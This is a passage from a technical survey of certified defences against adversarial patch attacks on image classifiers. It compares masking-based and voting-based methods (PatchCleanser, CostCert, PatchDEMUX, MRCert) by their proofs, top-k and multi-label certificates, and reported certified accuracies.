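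On ImageNette with a ResNet-50, this defence restored the right label for 94.4%, 96.0% and 95.9% of successfully attacked images, for patches of 1%, 2% and 3%. PatchCleanser restored the right label for 92.2%, 91.2% and 90.3%, but Mehrotra and colleagues ran PatchCleanser with three masks per side instead of six. PatchCleanser's own paper reports a *certified* accuracy of 94.4% on ImageNette against the 2% patch, using a ResNet and 36 masks, so a better-configured version might well have matched the new defence.

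Choosing what share of pixels to blur also involves an assumption about the patch's size. When Mehrotra and colleagues blurred only 2% of the pixels for each concept, the defence recovered 61.9% of the images with a 1% patch and 52.1% of those with a 3% patch. They didn't test patches larger than 3%, which could need more blurring than the default. They also didn't test a patch designed to mislead CRAFT itself, an attack they consider possible and leave to future work.

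## Why the proof covers one label and not a top-k list

Many applications show several labels instead of one, such as a shopping app that lists the products that best match a photo. A certificate for such a list guarantees that the true label stays among the $k$ labels returned, whatever the patch. With $k = 1$, this is the certificate described so far.

In the CostCert paper, which presents a voting-based defence for top-$k$ lists, Zhou and colleagues show patched product photos that fooled the shopping sites Taobao and JD.com. One patch pushed the right product into second place, and another pushed it out of the top two. They write that masking-based defences "cannot" certify top-$k$ predictions because the proof relies on every masked copy getting the true label, but later they say only that such defences are hard to extend.

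Strictly speaking, PatchCleanser can certify a top-$k$ list. A defender can put PatchCleanser's label first and fill the other places with any labels. Every image with a top-1 certificate then also has a top-$k$ certificate, so PatchCleanser certifies at least 62.1% of ImageNet images against the 2% patch for a list of any length.

There is reason to expect that a longer list would let masks certify more images. Pictures labelled "screen", for example, are rarely certified, but "screen" and "monitor" may well both stay in the classifier's top two under every pair of masks.

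### What goes wrong with two labels

The obvious extension of double masking replaces each prediction with a list of the classifier's $k$ highest-scoring labels. For each first mask, the defence adds every second mask in turn and keeps the labels that appear in all the resulting lists. If the true label is in the list for every pair of masks on the clean image, the defence keeps it whenever the first mask hides the patch, as in the original procedure.

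A wrong label can survive too. Suppose the six-pixel strip shows a dog, only mask A hides the patch, and $k = 2$. Without the patch, the classifier's list is "dog, wolf" under every pair of masks. The attacker changes the list to "wolf, cat" whenever the patch is visible. If mask B comes first, the lists are "dog, wolf" when A is added and "wolf, cat" otherwise. Only "wolf" appears in all of them, so the defence finds a consensus on a wrong label.

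With $k = 1$ this can't happen, because "dog" is the only label predicted under A and B, so no second label can survive. Xiang and colleagues rely on this in the PatchCleanser proof. Zhou and colleagues still describe masking-based recovery as agreement on a single label in the MRCert paper.

The defence could return every label that survives under any first mask. This pool always contains the true label, because it survives under the mask that hides the patch. In the example, the pool is "dog, wolf", which still fits a list of two. But the honest lists may differ between pairs of masks. Suppose the runner-up to "dog" is "wolf" under A alone and under A and B, but "fox" under A and C. The attacker can then produce the following lists.

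| First mask | A added | B added | C added | Labels in all three lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | dog, wolf | dog, wolf | dog, fox | dog |
| B | dog, wolf | wolf, cat | wolf, fox | wolf |
| C | dog, fox | wolf, fox | fox, cat | fox |

The pool now has three labels, and the defence may return only two. No rule can guarantee from this table that those two include the true label, because any of the three might be true. The same nine lists could come from a picture of a wolf with a patch that only B hides, or from a picture of a fox with a patch that only C hides.

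With 36 masks and lists of two, the pool can grow to 36 labels in the extreme case where each of the other 35 masks, combined with the one that hides the patch, gives a different runner-up on the clean image.

For many images the pool would stay small, and the tester can check this in advance. A wrong label that survives under some first mask must also appear in the list for that mask combined with the one hiding the patch, and the patch can't affect that list. So for each mask, the tester collects all the labels in the clean image's lists that involve that mask. If the true label is in every list and no mask has more than five labels, the pool never exceeds five, and the image has a top-5 certificate. An image whose lists contain only "screen" and "monitor" would get a top-2 certificate.

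By this argument, masks can in principle certify some lists. None of the masking papers discussed so far reports how many images would pass such a check. The check would also be slow, because the defence would need up to 666 classifier runs for an ordinary clean image, whereas double masking usually stops after 36.

The example applies to only one extension, so a defence that used the scores behind the lists, or a third mask, might do better. So far, though, the proofs for lists have come from voting.

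### Why votes can be ranked

A voting-based defence can rank the labels by their votes. CostCert classifies 224 vertical bands of each picture, each 19 pixels wide, and counts each band's predicted label as one vote. A 32×32 patch touches at most 50 bands, so the attacker controls at most 50 votes. The true label only needs enough votes to stay in the top k however the attacker assigns those 50, so the votes don't have to be unanimous.

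Xiang and colleagues had already given a top-$k$ rule in an appendix to the PatchGuard paper. For each patch position, they compute the lowest possible total for the true label and the highest possible total for each wrong label. They then count the wrong labels whose highest total exceeds the true label's lowest. The image has a top-$k$ certificate if this count is below $k$ at every position.

With BagNet and the 2% patch on ImageNet, PatchGuard certified 26.0% of the images for $k = 1$, 43.8% for $k = 2$ and 52.9% for $k = 5$. Most of the gain comes from going from $k = 1$ to $k = 2$. For about 18% of the images, PatchGuard's analysis could not rule out a top-1 attack, but it found at most one wrong label that might overtake the true one at any given patch position.

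Zhou and colleagues noticed that this rule gives the attacker too many votes. In their example, nine of 17 bands vote "panda", four vote "dog" and four vote "cat". The patch touches three of the "panda" bands. The attacker can't change the other 14 votes, which Zhou and colleagues call the clean votes. Six of these are for "panda", four for "dog" and four for "cat".

Comparing the labels one pair at a time counts the attacker's three votes twice. "Dog" could get all three and reach seven, which beats six for "panda", and so could "cat". Since both might overtake "panda", the comparison certifies only $k = 3$, which guarantees nothing with three labels. But the attacker can't give the same three votes to both. Pushing "panda" out of the top two means raising "dog" and "cat" to at least six each, which takes 2 + 2 = 4 votes, one more than the attacker has. "Panda" therefore stays in the top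 two.

The 17-band picture therefore has a certificate for $k = 2$. This holds for other patch positions too, because "panda" is most vulnerable when all three touched bands had voted for it. There is no certificate for $k = 1$, because two votes are enough for "dog" to tie with "panda".

With 1,000 classes, the double counting gives each of the 999 wrong labels the full budget of 50 votes in its own comparison. That adds up to 49,950 votes, though only 224 bands vote. Checking every way of distributing the 50 votes would avoid the double counting, but there are about $10^{86}$ ways for each patch position.

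### The smallest tie cost

CostCert needs only the cheapest way to push the true label off the list. For a given patch position, let $a_y$ be the number of clean votes for label $y$, and let $a_*$ be the number for the true label. Some wrong labels, say $w$ of them, may already have at least $a_*$ clean votes. To fill a list of $k$ with wrong labels, the attacker has to raise another $k - w$ of them to $a_*$. The cheapest to raise are those with the most clean votes. If $Y$ is the set of these $k - w$ labels, the smallest tie cost is

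$$C_k = \sum_{y \in Y} (a_* - a_y).$$

If $w$ is already $k$ or more, $C_k$ is zero. The image has a top-$k$ certificate if $C_k$ exceeds the attacker's budget at every patch position. The calculation treats a tie as a win for the attacker, so the guarantee doesn't depend on how the system breaks ties.

This is easy to compute because the clean votes are the same for every patch at a given position. The tester sorts the labels once and adds up the differences. Zhou and colleagues report that analysing the whole ImageNet validation set took 1,048 seconds, not counting the much larger job of classifying the 224 bands of each picture.

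The table gives their certified accuracies, in per cent, for the 2% patch on ImageNet. All three methods use a ViT trained on bands. The pairwise comparison and CostCert count the same votes and differ only in the proof. PatchGuard also discards a window of votes for each label.

| Labels in the list | Pairwise comparison | PatchGuard | CostCert | CostCert, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.0 | 43.5 | 41.0 | 70.3 |
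| 2 | 47.2 | 52.5 | 52.8 | 80.2 |
| 3 | 49.8 | 57.1 | 59.4 | 84.2 |
| 4 | 51.2 | 60.0 | 63.6 | 86.3 |
| 5 | 52.1 | 62.2 | 66.4 | 87.7 |

The new proof certifies no more than the pairwise comparison at $k = 1$, because the attacker has to promote only one wrong label and can use the whole budget on it. By $k = 5$ it certifies 14.3 points more from identical votes, so differences in training or architecture cannot explain the gain.

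The advantage is greatest for large patches. A 96-pixel patch touches up to 114 of the 224 bands. Zhou and colleagues found 2,365 ImageNet pictures for which every band votes for the true label. The patch can leave as few as 110 of those votes intact and give the attacker the other 114, enough to lift any single wrong label above the true one. Pairwise comparison therefore counts all 999 wrong labels as ones that might overtake it. But raising two wrong labels to 110 votes each would take 220 votes, so CostCert certifies all these pictures for $k = 2$.

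At this patch size, CostCert still certified between 29.9% and 57.3% of images for lists of five or ten labels on the three datasets tested.

### Is CostCert better than PatchCleanser for lists?

Zhou and colleagues left masking-based defences out of their experiments, partly because those defences certify only the top label. But a top-1 certificate is a stronger guarantee than a top-$k$ one, so PatchCleanser's 62.1% is a fair baseline for every $k$. CostCert is below that baseline for $k = 1$, 2 and 3, and exceeds it at $k = 4$, with 63.6%.

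The same happens with the other two patch sizes. For $k = 4$, CostCert certifies 66.9% against the 1% patch and 60.8% against the 3% patch, while PatchCleanser certifies 66.4% and 59.0% for a single label. On CIFAR-100, with a patch covering 2.4% of the image, CostCert certifies 68.4% even at $k = 5$, which is below PatchCleanser's 69.2% for a single label.

The figures come from separate papers, so a lead of one or two points shouldn't count for much. Both defences use a ViT-Base pretrained on ImageNet-21k, and both papers test on the full ImageNet validation set, but CostCert is fine-tuned with vertical bands and PatchCleanser with Cutout. Better mask training can also change the $k$ at which CostCert overtakes PatchCleanser. With Greedy Cutout, Saha and colleagues raised PatchCleanser's certified accuracy for the 3% patch to 62.3%, a figure CostCert passes only at $k = 5$.

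Like Levine and Feizi's method, CostCert runs without an estimate of the patch size, a practical advantage that these percentages don't measure. But its top label is right for only 70.3% of clean images, compared with 83.9% for PatchCleanser, and people searching by photo presumably look at the first result most.

The top-$k$ certificate also does not rule out the dangers Zhou and colleagues use to motivate it, such as a patch putting a counterfeit product or a toxic herb at the top of the list. A top-5 certificate permits this as long as the correct label is still among the five. Only a top-1 certificate keeps the toxic herb out of first place. A top-5 certificate makes more sense where someone competent checks the whole list before acting on it.

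A defender could put PatchCleanser's label first and fill the remaining $k-1$ places from CostCert's ranking. The true label is then guaranteed to be in the list if it has a top-1 certificate from PatchCleanser or a top-$(k-1)$ certificate from CostCert. How many more images this would certify depends on how much the two certified sets overlap, which nobody seems to have measured.

### PatchDEMUX: one question for each label

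A picture may also need several labels because it shows several things. A multi-label classifier scores each possible label and reports every one that passes a threshold. In *WIP*, a workshop paper from February 2024, Jacob, Xiang and Mittal adapted double masking to this task as Multi-Label PatchCleanser. The following year they developed it into *PatchDEMUX*, a framework that can use other single-label defences in place of double masking.

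Both systems turn the task into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the picture contains a dog or whether it contains a bicycle. Double masking answers each question separately. Every question has exactly one right answer, so the $k = 1$ proof applies unchanged. If the classifier answers the dog question correctly under every pair of masks, no patch can change the final answer about the dog, even if the classifier gets the bicycle question wrong.

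The classifier outputs a decision for every label in a single run, so the defence doesn't need separate runs for each label. It is still much slower with 80 labels, because at least one of them is much more likely to cause a disagreement and need a second round of masking. *PatchDEMUX* reports a median of 5.7 seconds per picture with 36 masks, compared with 1.5 seconds when the defence decides only one label and 0.03 seconds for the undefended classifier.

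Certified accuracy doesn't suit this task, because a picture can have some labels right and others wrong. The tester instead assumes the worst for each label without a certificate. If the object is present, the attacker makes the defence miss it. If it is absent, the attacker makes the defence report it. With $TP$ for the present labels that have a certificate, $FN$ for the present labels without one and $FP$ for the absent labels without one, this gives

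$$\text{certified precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}, \qquad \text{certified recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}.$$

Precision is the share of reported labels that are right, and recall is the share of present labels that the defence reports. Raising the threshold usually improves precision and lowers recall.

On MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with 80 labels, Multi-Label PatchCleanser reached a certified precision of 47.4% and a certified recall of 38.6%. The classifier was ResNet-based and the patch covered 2% of the picture. *PatchDEMUX* used a ViT for its main results and varied the threshold. The next table gives precision, in per cent, at three levels of recall. The last row uses the earlier point that a single patch can't be in two places at once.

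| Setting | 25% recall | 50% recall | 75% recall | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, undefended | 99.9 | 99.7 | 96.1 | 91.1 |
| No attack, defended | 99.9 | 99.2 | 87.8 | 85.3 |
| Certified | 95.4 | 51.0 | 22.7 | 41.8 |
| Certified, one patch location | 95.7 | 56.0 | 26.4 | 44.9 |

Converted to counts, the last row means that for every 100 labels that belong to the test pictures, a strict threshold guarantees 25 and lets the attacker add about one wrong label. A moderate threshold guarantees 50 and allows about 39 wrong ones. A threshold loose enough to guarantee 75 would let the attacker add more than 200, making the output close to useless.

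These bounds are pessimistic. Even the last row combines the patch position that causes the most missed labels with the one that causes the most false labels, although these may be different positions. Certified average precision is 46.0% if the attacker tries only to cause missed labels, and 49.5% if the attacker tries only to cause false ones. On PASCAL VOC, another photograph collection, which has only 20 labels, *PatchDEMUX* reaches a certified average precision of 56.0%.

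In the workshop paper, the location argument gives a stronger guarantee for a photo of a dog, a person and a bicycle. None of the three labels has a certificate, so counting the certified labels guarantees nothing. But Jacob and colleagues found no mask that contributed to the failure of more than one label. A patch can therefore remove at most one of them, and the defence will find at least two of the three objects.

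The defence can miss small objects even without an attack. In the workshop experiment, adding it raised precision on clean pictures from 88.1% to 92.7% but lowered recall from 79.2% to 61.8%. Jacob and colleagues suspect that the masks hide small objects, which fits how double masking treats a wrong minority label. If one mask covers a whole toaster, the resulting "no" passes round two, and the defence drops the toaster even though the prediction was "yes" under the other 35 masks. A false "yes" can be dropped in the same way, which would explain the better precision.

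The area under the certified precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect, therefore differs greatly between labels. It was 0.858 for "person" and 0.013 for "toaster", although the undefended classifier scored only 0.333 on "toaster".

None of this is a top-$k$ certificate. *PatchDEMUX* returns a set of labels with no order and no fixed length. A patch can't remove a certified label, but it can add any number of wrong labels that the certificates don't exclude. A shopping app with room for five products would have to choose which labels to use, presumably by score, and the patch can change the scores. The right product could then be left out even though the defence had correctly included its label in the set.

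## What the certificate says about an image met in use

For 62.1% of ImageNet's validation images, PatchCleanser returns the true label whatever patch an attacker adds over 2% of the image. Someone running the defence usually wants to know whether the label it has just returned for one photograph is right, which this figure doesn't establish. The photograph comes without a true label, and it may already contain a patch.

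The 62.1% applies to new photographs only as an average. If they resemble the test set, about 62% of them are safe in the same sense, but the figure doesn't identify which ones. Attackers who know the network can run the two-mask check on several road signs and put the sticker on one that fails, so every attacked image could come from the 38% without a certificate. The PatchCleanser and PatchCURE papers claim only the population-level estimate.

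### Certifying the image that arrives

Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, describe a way to get a guarantee for a single image. (Semantic segmentation means labelling every pixel, but the argument works for whole images too.) It relies on a symmetry. If the attacker made $x'$ from the clean image $x$ by changing one patch, then changing the same patch back turns $x'$ into $x$:

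$$x' \in \mathcal{A}_{\mathcal{R}}(x) \;\Longrightarrow\; x \in \mathcal{A}_{\mathcal{R}}(x').$$

Suppose the defence can prove that its label stays the same for every one-patch change to the image it received. The clean image is one of those changed versions, so it must get the same label, even though nobody has seen it.

Some attacks lack this symmetry. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, give the example of an attacker who inserts words into a text. Undoing the attack means deleting words, so the certificate has to cover deletions.

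The argument doesn't apply to defences that only raise alarms. As Yatsura and colleagues point out, these defences' guarantee depends on checking the clean image as well as the attacked one, and the clean image isn't available.

Voting-based defences can use it, but it requires a large majority. With 19-pixel bands, a 32×32 patch can change at most 50 of the 224 votes. This can reduce a label's lead by up to 100, so the label needs a lead of more than 100 to be certified. A patched image is therefore sure to keep its certificate only if the label's lead on the clean image was more than 200.

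### Why double masking can't certify a successful attack

In the MRCert paper, from October 2026, Zhou and colleagues show what happens when a defender tries the same thing with double masking. Since there is no true label in use, they substitute the classifier's prediction on the unmasked image, so the received image $\hat{x}$ gets a certificate if

$$F(\hat{x} \odot M_0 \odot M_1) = F(\hat{x}) \quad \text{for all } M_0, M_1 \in \mathcal{M}.$$

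Suppose a clean image $x$ passes this check, and an attacker adds a patch that changes the unmasked prediction, so that $F(x') \neq F(x)$. Then $x'$ always fails. The proof needs only the mask $M^*$ that hides the patch. Under that mask the two images are identical, so

$$F(x' \odot M^*) = F(x \odot M^*) = F(x) \neq F(x').$$

The check requires every masked prediction to match $F(x')$, and this one doesn't.

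The returned label is still right, because PatchCleanser's theorem applies to $x$ and double masking therefore recovers the clean prediction from $x'$. But the defender can't tell $x'$ from an image on which double masking has failed.

Dropping the unmasked prediction from the check helps very little. A defender could require only that all the two-mask predictions agree. This is sound, because PatchCleanser's proof also works with the shared label in place of the true one. But the pairs that include $M^*$ give the clean prediction, so a patch breaks the agreement if it changes the label under any other pair, as an effective patch nearly always will. The certificate would then be available on many clean images but missing on almost all attacked ones, where the user needs it most.

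### Why more masks don't help

To certify an image $x'$ that already has a patch, the defence must allow for a second one. Changing $x'$ with one patch can restore the clean image, but it can also produce an image with the old patch still in place and a new one elsewhere.

The two-patch version of PatchCleanser can't certify $x'$ either. It requires the right label under every set of up to four masks, which protects a clean image against two patches. But the four masks may all be the same one, so the sets include $M^*$ on its own, and the prediction under $M^*$ differs from $F(x')$. Any rule that compares every masked prediction with the unmasked one fails for the same reason, however many masks it uses.

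Zhou and colleagues attribute the difficulty to treating every input alike. A fixed rule designed for two patches must allow for two on any input, so certifying an already patched input would mean allowing for still more. They therefore use different tests for clean and patched images.

### How MRCert works

MRCert tries the following tests in order and returns the label from the first one that passes. The last column gives the stricter condition for a certificate.

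| Test | Label returned | Condition for a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Every pair of masks gives the unmasked prediction | the unmasked prediction | every set of three masks gives it too |
| 2. Some mask keeps its label when any two more are added | the label under that mask | some mask keeps its label when any three more are added |
| 3. Some pair of masks keeps its label when any two more are added | the label under that pair | none issued |
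| 4. None of the above | the unmasked prediction | none issued |

An image that passes the first test shows no sign of an effective patch. The second test is meant to catch images with one effective patch, and the third those with two. This count of patches is rough, because a clean image that is hard to classify under some masks can also end up in the later rows.

Suppose the classifier labels a clean picture of a dog "dog" without masks and under every set of up to four masks. An attacker adds a patch that changes the unmasked prediction to "cat". The first test fails because the mask that hides the patch changes the prediction back to "dog". With that mask in place, two more masks only hide more of the clean picture, so the second test passes with "dog". Adding a third extra mask doesn't change the label either, so MRCert issues a certificate.

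The proof that this certificate is sound compares the received image with any other image that differs from it only within one patch region. Mask A is the one that earned the certificate, and mask B hides that region. With both masks in place, the two images are identical, and the label is "dog" even if two more masks are added. Each of the first three tests tries every way of adding two masks, including A and B together, so whichever test passes must pass with "dog".

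One of them passes, because A satisfies the second test if it hides the region by itself, and otherwise A and B together satisfy the third. Every one-patch change to the received image therefore gets the label "dog", including the clean image. The second test adds two masks, rather than the one that double masking adds, so that it can include both A and B.

The attacker could have used any patch in the threat model on the dog picture. If a clean image keeps its unmasked prediction under every set of four masks, MRCert returns that label for all its patched copies and certifies each of them. Zhou and colleagues call such an image "round-trip certified". The condition is almost the same as PatchCleanser's for two patches.

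All this assumes that every input is either a clean image or a clean image with one patch of the planned size added. A much larger patch could stay partly visible under any three masks and make the classifier predict "cat" every time, and MRCert would then certify "cat".

### Results on attacked images

Zhou and colleagues tested MRCert on the PatchCURE network with single columns and six of its 12 attention layers before the masks. They attacked 500 random ImageNet images, with 80 random starts per image and 150 optimisation steps per start. The table gives the results in per cent, where "certified" means the defence returned the right label and issued a certificate.

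| Patch | Undefended, right | PatchCURE, right | PatchCURE, certified | MRCert, right | MRCert, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16×16 | 14.6 | 67.6 | 12.8 | 62.4 | 44.2 |
| 32×32 | 0.0 | 62.2 | 0.0 | 49.0 | 24.8 |

The paper's headline figure is an "adversarial certified accuracy" of 35.1% for the 16-pixel patch, against 0% for PatchCURE. It covers only the patched images that the undefended network mislabels, about 427 of the 500, so MRCert certified the right label for about 150 images. The network had probably already mislabelled some of the 427 before the attack.

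PatchCURE's zero follows from the definitions, because its check certifies only the unmasked prediction, which is wrong for all of these images.

A 16×16 patch covers 0.5% of the image, a quarter of the area of the standard 32×32 patch. With the larger patch, MRCert's adversarial certified accuracy falls to 24.8%. On ImageNette, it is 88.1% with the smaller patch and 80.2% with the larger.

MRCert returns the right label less often than PatchCURE, by 5 points for the smaller patch and 13 for the larger, so a user who never looks at the certificates would do better with PatchCURE. MRCert's second test is harder to pass than the second round of double masking, and if all the tests fail, it returns the unmasked prediction, which is usually wrong on these images.

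The attack targeted the network's unmasked prediction and did not account for MRCert's tests. A better attack could reduce these figures, so the guaranteed ones matter more. Zhou and colleagues computed the guaranteed figures from clean ImageNet validation images. VOT-CrossCert, the voting-based defence they used for comparison, issues certificates in the way Yatsura and colleagues proposed.

| Patch | Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Round-trip certified |
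|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16×16 | PatchCURE | 81.6% | 63.5% | impossible |
| 16×16 | MRCert | 81.3% | 57.8% | 38.7% |
| 16×16 | VOT-CrossCert | 71.4% | 50.9% | 30.5% |
| 32×32 | PatchCURE | 81.4% | 53.4% | impossible |
| 32×32 | MRCert | 81.3% | 39.5% | 15.6% |
| 32×32 | VOT-CrossCert | 71.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% |

For 38.7% of the images, no 16-pixel patch can change the correct prediction or remove its certificate. MRCert's clean accuracy is almost as high as PatchCURE's, but its certified accuracy is 6 points lower for the smaller patch and 14 points lower for the larger.

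With the 32-pixel patch, MRCert certifies the right label on 39.5% of clean images, but only 15.6% are sure to keep their certificate under attack. An attacker may be able to remove the certificate from many of the others. If the system stops whenever a certificate is missing, removing one has the same effect as forcing an alarm in Minority Reports. A missing certificate is also weak evidence of an attack, because many clean images don't get one.

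### Masks and running time

The drop with larger patches is probably due mainly to the shape of the masks. The network has 14 columns. A 16-pixel patch can corrupt two of them, a 32-pixel patch three and a 48-pixel patch four.

| Patch | Masks | Most hidden by two masks | By three | By four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16×16 | 13 | 29% | 43% | 57% |
| 32×32 | 12 | 43% | 64% | 86% |
| 48×48 | 11 | 57% | 86% | 100% |

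Against a 48-pixel patch, four masks can hide the whole feature map, which makes round-trip certificates practically impossible.

Square masks would probably do much better. Zhou and colleagues rule out PatchCURE's 2×2 version, saying the masks would hide all the features. Double columns would, but four of the square masks hide at most 16 of the 49 groups. PatchCURE's 34.9% against two 32×32 patches came from the 2×2 version, under nearly the same condition as a round-trip certificate. Square masks could therefore perhaps double MRCert's 15.6%, but with a clean accuracy of only about 72%. Training with more masks might help too, since Zhou and colleagues trained the network with only one or two at a time.

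Certifying the whole ImageNet validation set with MRCert took 34 hours on one NVIDIA 3090 graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds per image. PatchCleanser's check takes slightly longer but is only needed in laboratory tests, whereas MRCert has to run its check in use on every image for which the user wants a certificate. With 13 masks, MRCert has up to 377 combinations of one to three masks to check, or up to 1,092 if it also needs combinations of four. The 36 masks that PatchCleanser applies to pixels would give 66,711. At the 191.7 images a second that Xiang and colleagues measured for an undefended ViT, checking that many combinations would take almost six minutes for a single image.

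Zargarbashi and colleagues reduce the computation needed to certify each input by accepting a weaker guarantee. Their method replaces a slow certificate with a fast test, tuned on sample images so that the average chance of approving an input whose label an attack has changed is at most, say, 5%. In one ImageNet experiment, this cut the certification step from 1,950 classifier runs to one. The method covers small changes spread over the whole image, not patches. Its guarantee is also an average over images like the samples, so an attacker who chooses the scene can again succeed more often than the average.

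### The clean prediction or the true label?

MRCert's certificate guarantees that the returned label is the one MRCert would have given without the patch. Zhou and colleagues assume that the classifier labels the clean image correctly, so in their theory the certified label is also the true one. If the classifier gets the clean image wrong, MRCert can certify the wrong label.

Zhou and colleagues raise this problem for VOT-CrossCert, whose lower clean accuracy leaves more wrong labels to certify. It also applies to MRCert, which mislabels 18.7% of clean ImageNet images. Their certified accuracy counts only certificates for correct labels, and they don't report how many wrong labels were certified. For a 16-pixel patch, 57.8% of clean images get the right label and a certificate. If all the mislabelled images got a certificate too, only 76% of certified labels would be right. The real share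 is probably much higher, because a classifier's mistakes tend to be less stable under masks, but anyone who plans to act on these certificates should measure it first.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, illustrate that a certified label can be wrong with a classifier that gives every image the same label. Its label is certified for every image and is nearly always wrong. They also stress that a certificate doesn't show whether anyone has attacked the image, and argue that users who expect more from a "guarantee" may drop other precautions. With MRCert, a user can rule out that a patch within the assumed size changed a certified label, but still needs other evidence that the label is correct.
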